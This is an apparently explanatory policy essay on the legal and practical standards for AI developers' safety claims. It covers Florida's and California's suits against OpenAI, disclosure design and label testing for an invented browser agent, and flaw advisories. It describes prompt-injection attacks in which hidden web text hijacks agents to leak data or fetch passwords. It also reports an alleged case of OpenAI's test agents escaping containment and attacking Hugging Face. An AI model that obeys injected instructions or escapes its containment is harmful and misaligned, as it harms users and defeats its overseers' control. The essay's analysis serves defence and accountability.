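The department used California's rules for car makers and dealers, so the result doesn't bind a court judging an AI company under consumer law. The reasoning still applies, because a name is part of the net impression and users see it more often than any disclaimer. A developer can easily rename a safeguard before launch, whereas Tesla had spent years building a reputation around Autopilot.

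### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested. The suit also covers far more than advertising, including negligence, defective design and the collection of children's data. Florida defines a deceptive act in almost the same words as the FTC. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which under Florida law includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

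In its lawsuit, Florida begins with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, which says "Built with safety in mind", and responds "Not so", according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. The state also cites OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) quotes another advertisement from the complaint, which told parents that OpenAI had built "always-on teen safety protections and additional parental controls" into ChatGPT.

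Florida disputes these claims, alleging that the free version had no age verification and that children could use ChatGPT without linking to a parent's account. It cites researchers who posed as teenagers and received advice on drug use, extreme diets and self-injury after a brief warning. It also describes the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged and helped him before his death.

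OpenAI rejects the allegations. *OpenAI and Sam Altman face Florida lawsuit alleging harm to minors* reports that the company pointed to its age-estimation technology, stronger safeguards for minors and tools for parents. The two sides therefore disagree about whether OpenAI does anything to find out how old its users are. They may still be describing the same system, because estimating age from behaviour is different from verifying it with a document.

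Dates will matter too, because Raine's death and the researchers' test came before OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Both are relevant to whether OpenAI knew of the danger and should have warned people earlier, but they are much weaker evidence that the protections it advertised later don't work. To prove that the later advertisements were false, Florida will need tests of the product as it was when they ran.

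### The advertisements and the help pages

OpenAI's guidance for parents is more careful than the advertising that Florida quotes. *Introducing parental controls* explains that linked teen accounts automatically get extra content protections, and warns that guardrails can fail. *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains what parents can't see, and *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the individual settings.

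| Advertising that Florida cites | OpenAI's guidance for parents |
|---|---|
| "Always-on teen safety protections" | Parents can turn the extra protections for linked accounts off, but teenagers can't |
| "Additional parental controls" | Parents can manage some settings and set quiet hours, but can't read or monitor conversations. They get safety notifications in "limited situations" |
| "Helps keep teens safe by default" | A setting that is on by default adds safeguards that "help reduce" sensitive content. Guardrails are "not foolproof and can be bypassed" |

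The first row may not be a contradiction, because OpenAI may have meant protections that apply to every user it believes to be under 18, separate from the ones that parents can switch off. But a parent who reads only the advertisement can't know that, and may not realise that linking the accounts makes any difference. If a reasonable parent would conclude that every teenager always has all the protections, OpenAI has to defend that meaning as well as the one it intended.

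The claim "Helps keep teens safe" is harder to judge. OpenAI can argue that "helps" implies only partial protection. Florida can reply that parents will remember "safe" and "by default" and so conclude that they need to do nothing. A survey of parents would be better evidence than either argument. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by using its own help-page wording in the advertisement, such as "Teen accounts filter out some sensitive content. Link your account to get alerts in some emergencies."

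OpenAI deserves credit for the help pages, but under the FTC's approach they might not make up for a misleading advertisement, since parents see the advertisement first. Florida similarly complains that OpenAI's general advertising promoted ChatGPT for tasks such as health care and running a farm without disclosing that it can be wrong. People see OpenAI's warning about mistakes, which appears beside the text box, only after the advertisement has persuaded them to try the product.

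### Where the state cases stand

Courts have so far ruled only on where Florida's case belongs, not on whether the advertising was deceptive. By July the suit was in federal court and the state was asking to return it to state court, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026). Florida had expressly limited its claims to state law. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a federal judge sent the case back in September.

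On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state wants to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, and bar it from misrepresenting the product's safety, reliability and accuracy. The request on advertising is narrower than Uthmeier's slogan, "Stop calling it safe", because OpenAI could still publish a true statement about a safeguard, including a favourable one.

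Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in separate private suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts accept that ChatGPT is not a product, that could defeat Florida's claims of defective design. It would do little against the deception claim, because Florida's consumer law covers advertising for services as well as goods.

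Other states have since sued, including eight in October 2026. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* likewise accuses the company of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, concerns a different kind of safety claim. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how it tests experimental models. OpenAI had given assurances that it monitored these models closely and ran them in secure environments they couldn't leave. But in July 2026 hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company has admitted losing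 control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

These are allegations, and California will have to prove that OpenAI's assurances were misleading when it made them. An attack by escaped agents shows that the containment failed, but precautions can fail even when a company has described them accurately. The state's more damaging allegation is that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and carried on despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If that is true, the company had reason to doubt its assurances while it was still giving them.

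California also says that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards during experiments. OpenAI's statement that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident could therefore be true without applying to the models in its laboratory. Companies that describe "our safeguards" should specify whether they mean those in the released product, internal testing or both. People who have never used ChatGPT cannot protect themselves from the risks of either, so they depend entirely on the company's description being accurate.

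### Safeguards that change answers silently

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on developers that suppress the accuracy of their models' answers. Under this proposal, mentioned earlier, hidden ideological steering may be consumer fraud. FTC policy statements describe how the agency intends to enforce existing law and don't create new offences.

The proposal may not cover a safeguard that weakens answers about dangerous work, because such a safeguard has no ideological purpose. The 1983 test could still apply to a practice like Anthropic's original plan to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling the user. A customer who pays for technical help assumes that the answers haven't been deliberately weakened, and their quality is central to the product. Disclosure in a long system card is a weak defence if reasonable customers never open it.

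A developer that blocks or redirects a request can display a notice, as Anthropic eventually decided to do. Notices are harder to use when training makes a model slightly more cautious on thousands of subjects, because no separate event triggers the added caution. In that case, the developer can describe the affected subjects on the product page and avoid claiming in advertising that the model gives its best answer to every question.

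### Laws written for safety statements

Some newer laws deal directly with what AI developers say about risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage it. It also forbids the largest developers to misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

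SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer could break this law by falsely claiming that a classifier stops a model from helping with biological weapons. Falsely claiming that a filter protects a user's email almost certainly wouldn't break it, so customers would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

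New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar approach. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers for false statements, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Both states also require reports of serious incidents, which are covered in the section on telling people when a safeguard fails.

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, requiring disclosure as well as accurate claims. Providers must judge the residual risk acceptable under Article 9. Under Article 13, they must also supply instructions for use that state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity deployers can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them or create risks. A provider that reported only "robust protection" would not meet this duty.

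EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of the Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot or browser agent usually isn't high-risk, so its developer may never have to write these instructions. They are still a good model for what a business customer could ask for.

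Consumer law in the EU and the UK already covers advertising for those products. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, and authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims. The UK has similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and its competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. A developer that meets the FTC's test with good evidence will probably meet most of these requirements, though it still needs local legal advice.

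### Whether liability rewards vagueness

Developers may object that these rules punish the companies that disclose most. The FTC acted against Workado partly because its "98 percent" claim was testable. A company that wrote "advanced AI detection" would have given the FTC much less to disprove.

The suits against OpenAI give this objection more support, because both Florida and California use the company's own disclosures of risk against it. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI disclosed that the model might give advice on committing crimes. California points out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A cautious lawyer could conclude that engineers should put less in writing.

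That conclusion overlooks which statements the states call deceptive. Florida mainly targets phrases such as "built with safety in mind" and "safe by default", which contain no figures. The GPT-4 report hurts OpenAI because the company allegedly told experts about a risk but told families the product was safe. If the advertisements had disclosed the same risk, the report would have supported them. A developer reduces its legal exposure by making its advertisements agree with its technical document. Deleting the document would leave an overconfident advertisement with no evidence behind it.

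Precise claims can also be legally safer than vague ones if they describe a test. "In our October test, 6 of 1,290 attacks succeeded" remains true after a new attack succeeds, provided that the developer reported the test honestly and doesn't imply that it covered every possible attack. A claim like "Protected against prompt injection" becomes harder to defend with each reported failure. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith gives developers more room to be specific about uncertain risks.

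Under the FTC's test, a developer that makes no safety claims and publishes no results usually has less to defend than one that publishes a figure slightly overstating its product's safety. The silent developer may face claims for failing to warn, but generally only after someone has been hurt. Deception law can therefore improve the statements companies choose to make, but it can't make them publish a failure rate. That requires either a disclosure rule like the EU's, extended to consumer products, or customers who refuse to buy a product without a published failure rate.

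### A checklist with three examples

The three claims checked in the table are invented. The first is on a product page, and only a test against one known jailbreak supports it. The second is in an advertisement for parents, whose children get the filter only after the accounts are linked. The third is on the settings screen of a browser agent, and a dated test record supports it.

| Question | "Blocks 99% of attacks" | "Always-on protection for teens" | "In our October test, about 5 in 1,000 hidden instructions got past this filter. New kinds may work more often." |
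|---|---|---|---|
| What will a reasonable reader believe? | Almost any attack will fail | Every teenager is protected from most harms without a parent doing anything | The filter usually works against known attacks but can fail |
| Is that true of the product as sold? | Unknown | No | Yes, if the test used the same version and settings |
| Did the company have evidence for that meaning on the day it published? | No, only for one jailbreak | No | Yes |
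| Is the main limit next to the claim? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the claim match the help page and system card? | No, if the card names the single jailbreak | No, if the help page explains linking | Yes, if all three use the October result |
| Could it affect what people buy or do? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish? | No | No | Yes, and review it when the model or the filter changes |

The company can narrow the first claim to what it tested: "Blocks over 99% of attempts to use one known jailbreak. Others may still work." For the second, it could write, "When you link your accounts, we filter out some sexual and violent content. Some will get through." If the marketing team finds either version too weak to advertise, the company needs a better safeguard or a different selling point.

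## Writing the statement and testing it on users

A statement can pass every legal check and still lead people to rely on a safeguard in the wrong situations. The developer has to write the statement and test it on readers to find out whether it does. This section uses the example of Tern, an invented browser agent with invented test results. Tern reads web pages, opens files and can act on any site where the user is signed in. Its safeguard is a filter that looks for hidden instructions.

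### One disclosure in three lengths

The shortest version is a notice on the screen where users choose what Tern may open:

> This filter checks web pages for hidden instructions. In November 2026 tests, 6 in 1,000 attacks still worked. The filter doesn't check files. We recommend keeping the agent away from attachments and your bank account.

The help page has room for the test conditions and for settings the user can change:

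> The hidden-instruction filter checks the text of web pages, including webmail, for commands meant to hijack the agent. Some get through. In our November 2026 test of Tern 2.1, about 6 in 1,000 attacks worked with the filter on, compared with 180 in 1,000 with it off. An attacker who keeps trying has a better chance. The filter doesn't check attachments, other files or text inside pictures, and we have tested it only in English. Before you start, turn off "Open files" in Settings. Sign out of your bank and payroll accounts, and of any email account the task doesn't need. We updated this statement on 20 November 2026.

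The system card entry is for security teams and for businesses that build on the model:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Hidden-instruction filter, Tern 2.1. Covers text on web pages, including webmail. Runs in the Tern app but not on the API |
| Test | An outside firm's adaptive attacker made ten attempts on each of 200 web pages that we had kept out of training |
| Result | Filter on: 12 of 2,000 attempts worked (0.6%), on 5 of the 200 pages. Filter off: 360 of 2,000 (18%) |
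| Repeated attempts | With 100 attempts per page and the filter on, at least one worked on 14 of 200 pages (7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 11%) |
| Known gaps | Attachments, other files and text in images. Languages other than English are untested. New kinds of attack may work more often |
| What to do | App users: turn off "Open files" and sign out of banking and payroll. API customers: plan for the 18% rate, and add and test your own filter |
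| Date | Tested 12 November 2026, published 20 November. We will repeat the test for each new model |

The advice about banks applies even though the filter checks banking pages. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an attack that the security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated on Perplexity's Comet browser. The user asked only for a summary of a page, but hidden text on the page made the agent carry out sensitive actions on other sites, such as fetching one-time passwords from email. The paper concludes that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking or company software. That standard is too strict for many people's email, so the advice on Tern's help page is to sign out of email only when the task doesn't need it.

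A shorter version can safely omit a detail if knowing it would not change what the reader should do. The table applies this test to Tern.

| Detail | Missing from | Why that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the filter off | Notice | The filter is on by default, and this screen doesn't ask users whether to keep it |
| Text in pictures | Notice | Users can't see which pictures contain instructions. Staying out of the bank limits the loss |
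| Languages | Notice | Safe only in English. In other languages, the notice must add that the filter is untested |
| Figure for repeated attempts | Notice, help page | The precautions are the same at 0.6% and at 7% |
| API | Notice, help page | App users always have the filter, and businesses need the card anyway |
| Counts, confidence interval, type of attacker | Notice, help page | They show how good the evidence is, but don't change which accounts to disconnect |

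These are the writer's guesses about what readers will do. The developer can check them by giving one group the notice and another the full help page, then comparing their decisions. If the help page readers are much more likely to keep Tern out of their email, the notice has left out something important.

### How drug regulators test a label

People who buy medicine without a prescription have only the label to guide them, much as Tern's users have only the notice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore sometimes requires manufacturers to test whether consumers understand a label before approving the product. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how to run these tests.

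The manufacturer first lists the messages that readers must understand and identifies those that would have the most serious consequences if misunderstood. For each of these, it sets a target, such as 90% of readers answering correctly, before it sees any results. It then recruits a varied group of people, including enough with weak reading skills to analyse their results separately. Researchers measure those skills with a short test because years of schooling are a poor substitute. The FDA recommends writing labels at a reading level of about ages 9 to 11, which would be a demanding standard for most AI help pages.

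The questions describe a situation and ask for a decision. In one of the FDA's examples, John has diabetes and wants to take the drug. The interviewer asks whether that is okay and then, "Why did you say that?" Someone who guesses has an even chance of getting the first question right, but will struggle to explain the answer. The FDA also advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, since people choose it when they don't know. In a test for an AI product, people would choose "check important information" for the same reason.

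The FDA calculates a 95% confidence interval for a label's score, which is a range of true scores reasonably compatible with the result, and passes the label only if the lower end of that range exceeds the target. To show that at least 80% of users understand that the filter doesn't check files, Tern's developer would need about 85% of 356 test participants to answer correctly.

The FDA used this method itself to test a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* tested the label on 710 people, a third of whom had low literacy. They read the label and talked through what they would do for a friend who had overdosed, then answered questions about other situations. The label met six of its eight targets. On the most important message, to call 911 immediately, 90.3% answered correctly, but the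 lower end of the confidence interval was 87.9%, below the 90% target.

The results also show that testing each message separately is not enough. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on medicine information, reports that 98.2% of the naloxone participants understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help. It also describes a contraceptive label that scored at least 95% on ten of eleven main messages but 89% on a warning for people who had previously had a blood clot. An average would have hidden that gap, which could kill someone. Tern's developer should similarly set the highest target for the message about banks and check how many readers understand both that message and the one about files.

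### Measuring the reliance gap

People can understand a label and still make the wrong decision, so the FDA has separate guidance for testing decisions. *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts participants by whether the drug is suitable for them and whether they choose to take it. With a good label, people choose the drug if it is suitable for them and decline it if it isn't.

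Developers can measure reliance on a safeguard in the same way. The reliance gap is the share of users who rely on the safeguard in cases it covers, minus the share who rely on it in cases it doesn't. The gap is 100 points if everyone makes the right choice, and zero if the statement doesn't help people tell the cases apart. In the invented results below, three groups each read a different statement about Tern.

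| Statement | Rely on it in covered cases | Rely on it in uncovered cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute claim: "Blocks hidden instructions" | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Generic disclaimer: "Tern can make mistakes" | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Scoped statement with an instruction: the notice above | 85% | 35% | 50 points |

The generic disclaimer makes people slightly more cautious everywhere, so the gap stays the same. The scoped statement reduces useful reliance by five points and over-reliance by 45 points.

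Before the test, the developer has to write down which cases count as covered. Otherwise, it could reclassify awkward cases after seeing the results. Comparing the prices of kettles in three online shops is covered, because Tern reads only web pages and can do little damage there. Summarising a CV that a stranger has sent as an attachment is not covered. A payment from the user's bank should also count as uncovered, even though the filter checks the page, because the developer has told people not to rely on the filter there.

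*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same two rates to study how people take advice from AI. They come from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from a general tendency to accept or reject it. The reliance gap mostly reflects that ability, but it weights both kinds of error equally. Rates of 100% and 50% give the same gap as rates of 50% and zero, although in the first case half the users rely on the feature where they shouldn't. Developers should therefore publish both rates and set a separate limit for dangerous cases. The FDA allows for this by letting manufacturers judge a label only on the people who shouldn't take the drug. By that standard, Tern's notice might still fail, since 35% of its readers rely on the filter where they shouldn't.

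### Why a trust survey would miss the difference

Many companies would test the three statements by asking readers how much they trust Tern. Suppose that trust follows the average rate of reliance across both kinds of case, which is 85% for the absolute claim, 83% for the disclaimer and 60% for the scoped notice. The scoped notice would then score lowest, even though it is the best of the three. An alarming message that reduced reliance to 60% in every case would get the same score as the notice, though the gap in reliance between the two kinds of case would be zero.

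Research on chatbots gives reason to expect such results. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students who reported more trust in a chatbot after using it also tended to accept more of its wrong answers (a correlation of 0.44). Satisfaction showed a similar but weaker pattern. A product team would normally welcome high scores on both. Bo and colleagues tested reminders and other changes to GPT-4o's advice. Participants gave the unmodified version the highest average ratings for confidence, accuracy and helpfulness, and on the logic questions it had the smallest reliance gap of the four versions.

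Asking users about trust still has some use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust questionnaire by McGrath and colleagues. Its scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Tern's developer could use the questionnaire to see whether a statement drives people away. Asking how trusting people are in general is less useful, since earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that this trait didn't predict how much they relied on AI.

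### How many people to test

The simplest way to compare statements is to give each person one statement and one case, then count the correct decisions. With half the cases covered and half not, the share of correct decisions is 50% plus half the reliance gap. An improvement from 60% to 70% correct means the gap has grown from 20 points to 40.

To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, with p as the average of the two, the number of people needed for each statement is

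n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For 60% and 70%, this gives about 356 people per statement. The constant 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the statements were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference one time in 20. The constant 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting an improvement of this size if one exists.

Smaller differences need far larger tests. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 people per statement, compared with about 90 for the hypothetical difference of 55% to 75% between the absolute claim and the scoped notice. Comparing three statements with one another makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. A standard correction for this raises the number of people needed per statement from 356 to about 475. Asking each person about several cases yields more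 data, but one person's answers tend to be similar, so the developer can't count them as if they came from different people.

The mix of test cases matters as much as the number of people tested. In everyday use, most tasks are probably covered, so a developer might reasonably use covered tasks for nine test cases in ten. With the invented rates, readers of the absolute claim would then be right 83% of the time (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%), and so would readers of the scoped notice (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 65%). The overall score would hide the 45-point difference between the two groups on uncovered tasks.

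### How published studies measure appropriate reliance

Researchers often report that kind of overall score. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of people's final decisions. The reviewers found three ways of judging whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Ten experiments counted how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. Another ten asked people for their own answer first and counted only cases where the AI then disagreed. This shows whether people changed their minds when they should have. Two examined whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

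Users of a safeguard don't give an initial answer to compare with their final one, so counting right and wrong decisions is a better fit. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI assessments of German sales listings, counts how often participants follow or override the AI, separately for correct and incorrect advice. The reliance gap can be calculated from these counts alone. They don't show whether a user understood the limit or guessed, but asking the FDA's question, "Why did you say that?", can.

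Bo and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of several interventions. The table shows reliance gaps calculated from their published rates. For the jars of chickpeas and jellybeans, a participant counts as relying on the advice if their answer moved more than halfway towards its estimate.

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice, logic | Followed bad advice, logic | Gap, logic | Gap, jars |
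|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 19 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 21 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 22 points |
| Answer left for the reader to work out | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 0 points |

A developer that tested only the logic questions might have chosen the version that leaves readers to work out the answer. In the jar task, people using that version were no better than chance at telling good advice from bad. They also took nearly twice as long over it as over the plain version, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate. Tern's developer should therefore test a statement on more than one kind of task before adopting it.

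The ranking also depends on the definition of reliance. When participants counted as relying only if they adopted the estimate almost completely, the gap for highlighting fell from 22 points to 7, and the reminder ranked higher, at 18 points. For a browser agent, "relying" could mean connecting an account, leaving the agent unattended or approving an action without reading it. The developer should choose one definition before the test, preferably the one that would expose the user to a loss.

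Bo and colleagues also found that, on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one, so, as with the private browsing notices, confidence was not a sign that people were right.

Two other experiments compared several designs, but their results don't give a reliance gap as directly. Warren and colleagues measured what people thought of an answer rather than whether they acted on it. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded what people did, and also found that a score for the whole answer or for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Raees and Papangelis report better results for methods that made people think before accepting advice or gave them a second opinion. All these experiments concern advice, so they are more useful for designing a test than for predicting which statement about a safeguard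 will work best.

### Limits of testing on readers

Participants in these tests make hypothetical choices with the text in front of them. The FDA warns that comprehension results don't predict how consumers will behave, and *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) shows how large the difference can be. In tests of a label for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, about 90% or more of people understood each separate point. But when people could obtain the drug, only 3 of the 209 who thought they could start taking it right away were right about every condition on the label. Many of the errors may have been harmless, but applying several conditions together was clearly much harder than understanding one. Tern's notice has an advantage because users have to remember only attachments and the bank.

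Many people won't read the notice. In one survey that Catlin and Brass cite, 42% of people said they read the whole label when taking a medicine for the first time. To allow for this, a developer can test the notice in a working copy of the product, giving people fake accounts and an ordinary task without drawing attention to the notice. The developer can then check which accounts people connected.

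A single session also can't show whether people will remember the limits a month later or start to ignore the notice. The developer could invite the same people back after several weeks of use and repeat the questions without showing them the text. It could also randomly show each new customer one of two acceptable versions and compare how many in each group turn off "Open files". That would measure real decisions over a longer period, but it would be wrong to withhold a necessary warning from one group for the comparison.

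Real attacks are too rare for the developer to judge a statement by the losses it prevents. The exposure assumed earlier for an ordinary user was one successful attack a year for every 270 people, so a group of 356 would suffer about one a year. Researchers can instead plant attacks in a staged inbox, but participants who see one every few minutes will probably become more alert than they would be at home. The test can still show which statement works better, though it may overstate how careful people will be after reading either one.

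The developer also has an interest in the result. It can write easy questions, choose cases that suit its preferred wording, or rerun the test until a version passes. The FDA wrote the naloxone label and designed the study itself, so it paid two outside firms to run the interviews and gave the results to reviewers who had not been directly involved. Those reviewers accepted the label even though it missed two targets. They gave plausible reasons, including strict marking and a score just short of the target on the 911 message, and advised manufacturers to look for better wording. A company with a launch date would be even more tempted to accept such reasons. Before testing, Tern's developer should publish the questions, the answer key and the pass mark, and have an outside firm recruit the participants and score their answers. It should then publish the results for every version it tested,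 including those that failed.

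## Telling people when a safeguard fails

Tern's notice is accurate only until someone finds a new way past the filter. The developer then has to tell users what failed, whether they may have lost anything and what to do now. Software companies do this with a security advisory, a public notice about a flaw in a particular product. AI developers can borrow most of the format, but parts of it depend on a kind of repair that is seldom possible for AI safeguards.

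### What a security advisory contains

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how companies should receive reports of security flaws and tell the public about them. Its advisory format includes these items:

| Item | What the customer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Affected products and versions | Decide whether the notice concerns them |
| Identifier | Match it with news reports and other suppliers' notices |
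| Description and impact | Work out what an attacker could have taken or changed |
| Severity | Decide which flaw to deal with first |
| Workaround and fix | Reduce the danger now, then remove it |
| Credit | Find the researcher's own account of the flaw |
| Revision history | See whether the advice has changed |

A security flaw's identifier usually comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which numbers each flaw it lists. Without an identifier, a security team that reads three articles about "the Copilot bug" can't be sure they describe the same flaw.

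Most advisories also include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains the system, warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. A flaw that scores 9.8 poses no risk to a company that doesn't use the product, while one that scores 6.5 may be urgent if criminals are already using it against the company's payroll server.

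Customers also need to know which flaws they can ignore. A supplier can use a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document to report, in a format that software can read, whether its product is affected by a flaw, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" has to give a reason, such as that its product doesn't contain the faulty component. A bank with 300 suppliers can then find the ten that need attention without writing to all of them.

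AI flaws sometimes fit this system well. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security had found and named EchoLeak. An attacker could use it to extract an organisation's private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft scored it 9.3, fixed it on its own servers, and told customers they didn't need to act and that it knew of none who had been harmed. The system worked here because the flaw had a definite effect, leaking private data, and because Microsoft could change the service for everyone at once.

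### Why AI safeguards fit the format badly

An ordinary software advisory lists a fixed version for customers to install, such as 4.2.1. An AI developer often has no such version to offer, because it fixes the problem by adding a classifier or adjusting a system prompt without changing the model's name. Its advisory should therefore give the dates and times when the exposure began and ended, and list the affected apps and interfaces. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't update their copies.

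Many fixes are partial. Retraining a model may reduce an attack's success rate from 40% to 2%, and VEX has no status for that, because "fixed" would be false and "affected" would hide a large improvement. The developer should give both rates and the number of attempts used to measure each.

Failures depend on wording and partly on chance, so a developer that tries a reported prompt once and gets a refusal hasn't shown that the report was wrong. The developer also has to decide what counts as one flaw. Giving each of a thousand rewrites of a successful prompt its own identifier would be useless, but marking a single identifier "fixed" would mislead customers if 50 of the rewrites still worked. It is better to assign an identifier to the technique and report how many variants the developer tested.

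Severity is harder to judge too, because two successful attacks on the same agent can do very different amounts of damage. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale that grades the worst action an agent took, based on the record of the run. At level 0, the agent does only what the user asked or refuses the injected instruction. At level 6, it takes a chain of increasingly harmful steps, such as sending private content to an outside address and then deleting the sent message. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, one defence had an attack success rate of zero, but the agent took an action outside the limits of its task. A customer who saw only the attack success rate would have missed that failure. Grades from language models mostly matched those from the scale's fixed rules, but the models tended to miss escalating chains, so a developer shouldn't leave the grading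 to a model alone.

### Which failures developers treat as flaws

A developer can't warn people about failures that nobody reports to it. Gleave argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both pay for certain reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also taken reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws.

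Google decides which AI flaws qualify for a reward by their effect. Its programme, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a Google product leak private data or act on a user's account, but not for jailbreaks or other problems with what a model writes. Researchers therefore have a clear rule for prompt injection, but the programme doesn't reward them for showing that a safeguard against dangerous advice doesn't work.

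A reporting address doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on a report. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Gleave reports that the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act on them. FAR.AI has an interest in this argument, since stronger reporting rules would give testers more influence. But a researcher with no contacts is unlikely to be treated better.

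A report of one flaw may also concern several companies, because a technique that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard AI Flaw Report and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to every affected developer. They also want legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, some of whom now keep their findings to themselves.

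Developers sometimes fix a flaw without telling customers. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes open a file without recording the access in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw but told Korman it would not issue a CVE or notify customers. It had promised in 2024 to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, but it rated this one only "important". A hospital that relies on the log to show who opened a patient's file could have gaps in its records and not know it.

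Fixing a flaw without announcing it is easier to defend for a hosted service than for installed software, because every customer of a hosted service gets the fix at once. Developers also adjust their classifiers so often that customers would soon stop reading notices if every change came with one. A reasonable rule is to publish a notice when users may already have lost something, when a customer has to act, or when a published claim is no longer true. The Copilot flaw meets the last condition, because customers had been told they had a complete log.

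Anthropic has announced some changes of this kind, including the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier, for which it rewrote the rules and consulted experts inside and outside the company. OpenAI's Atlas post likewise announced a defence against a new class of attack. Anthropic had been less open about Fable 5's hidden limits, which Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found on page 13 of the system card.

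### Claude Fable 5, from launch to return

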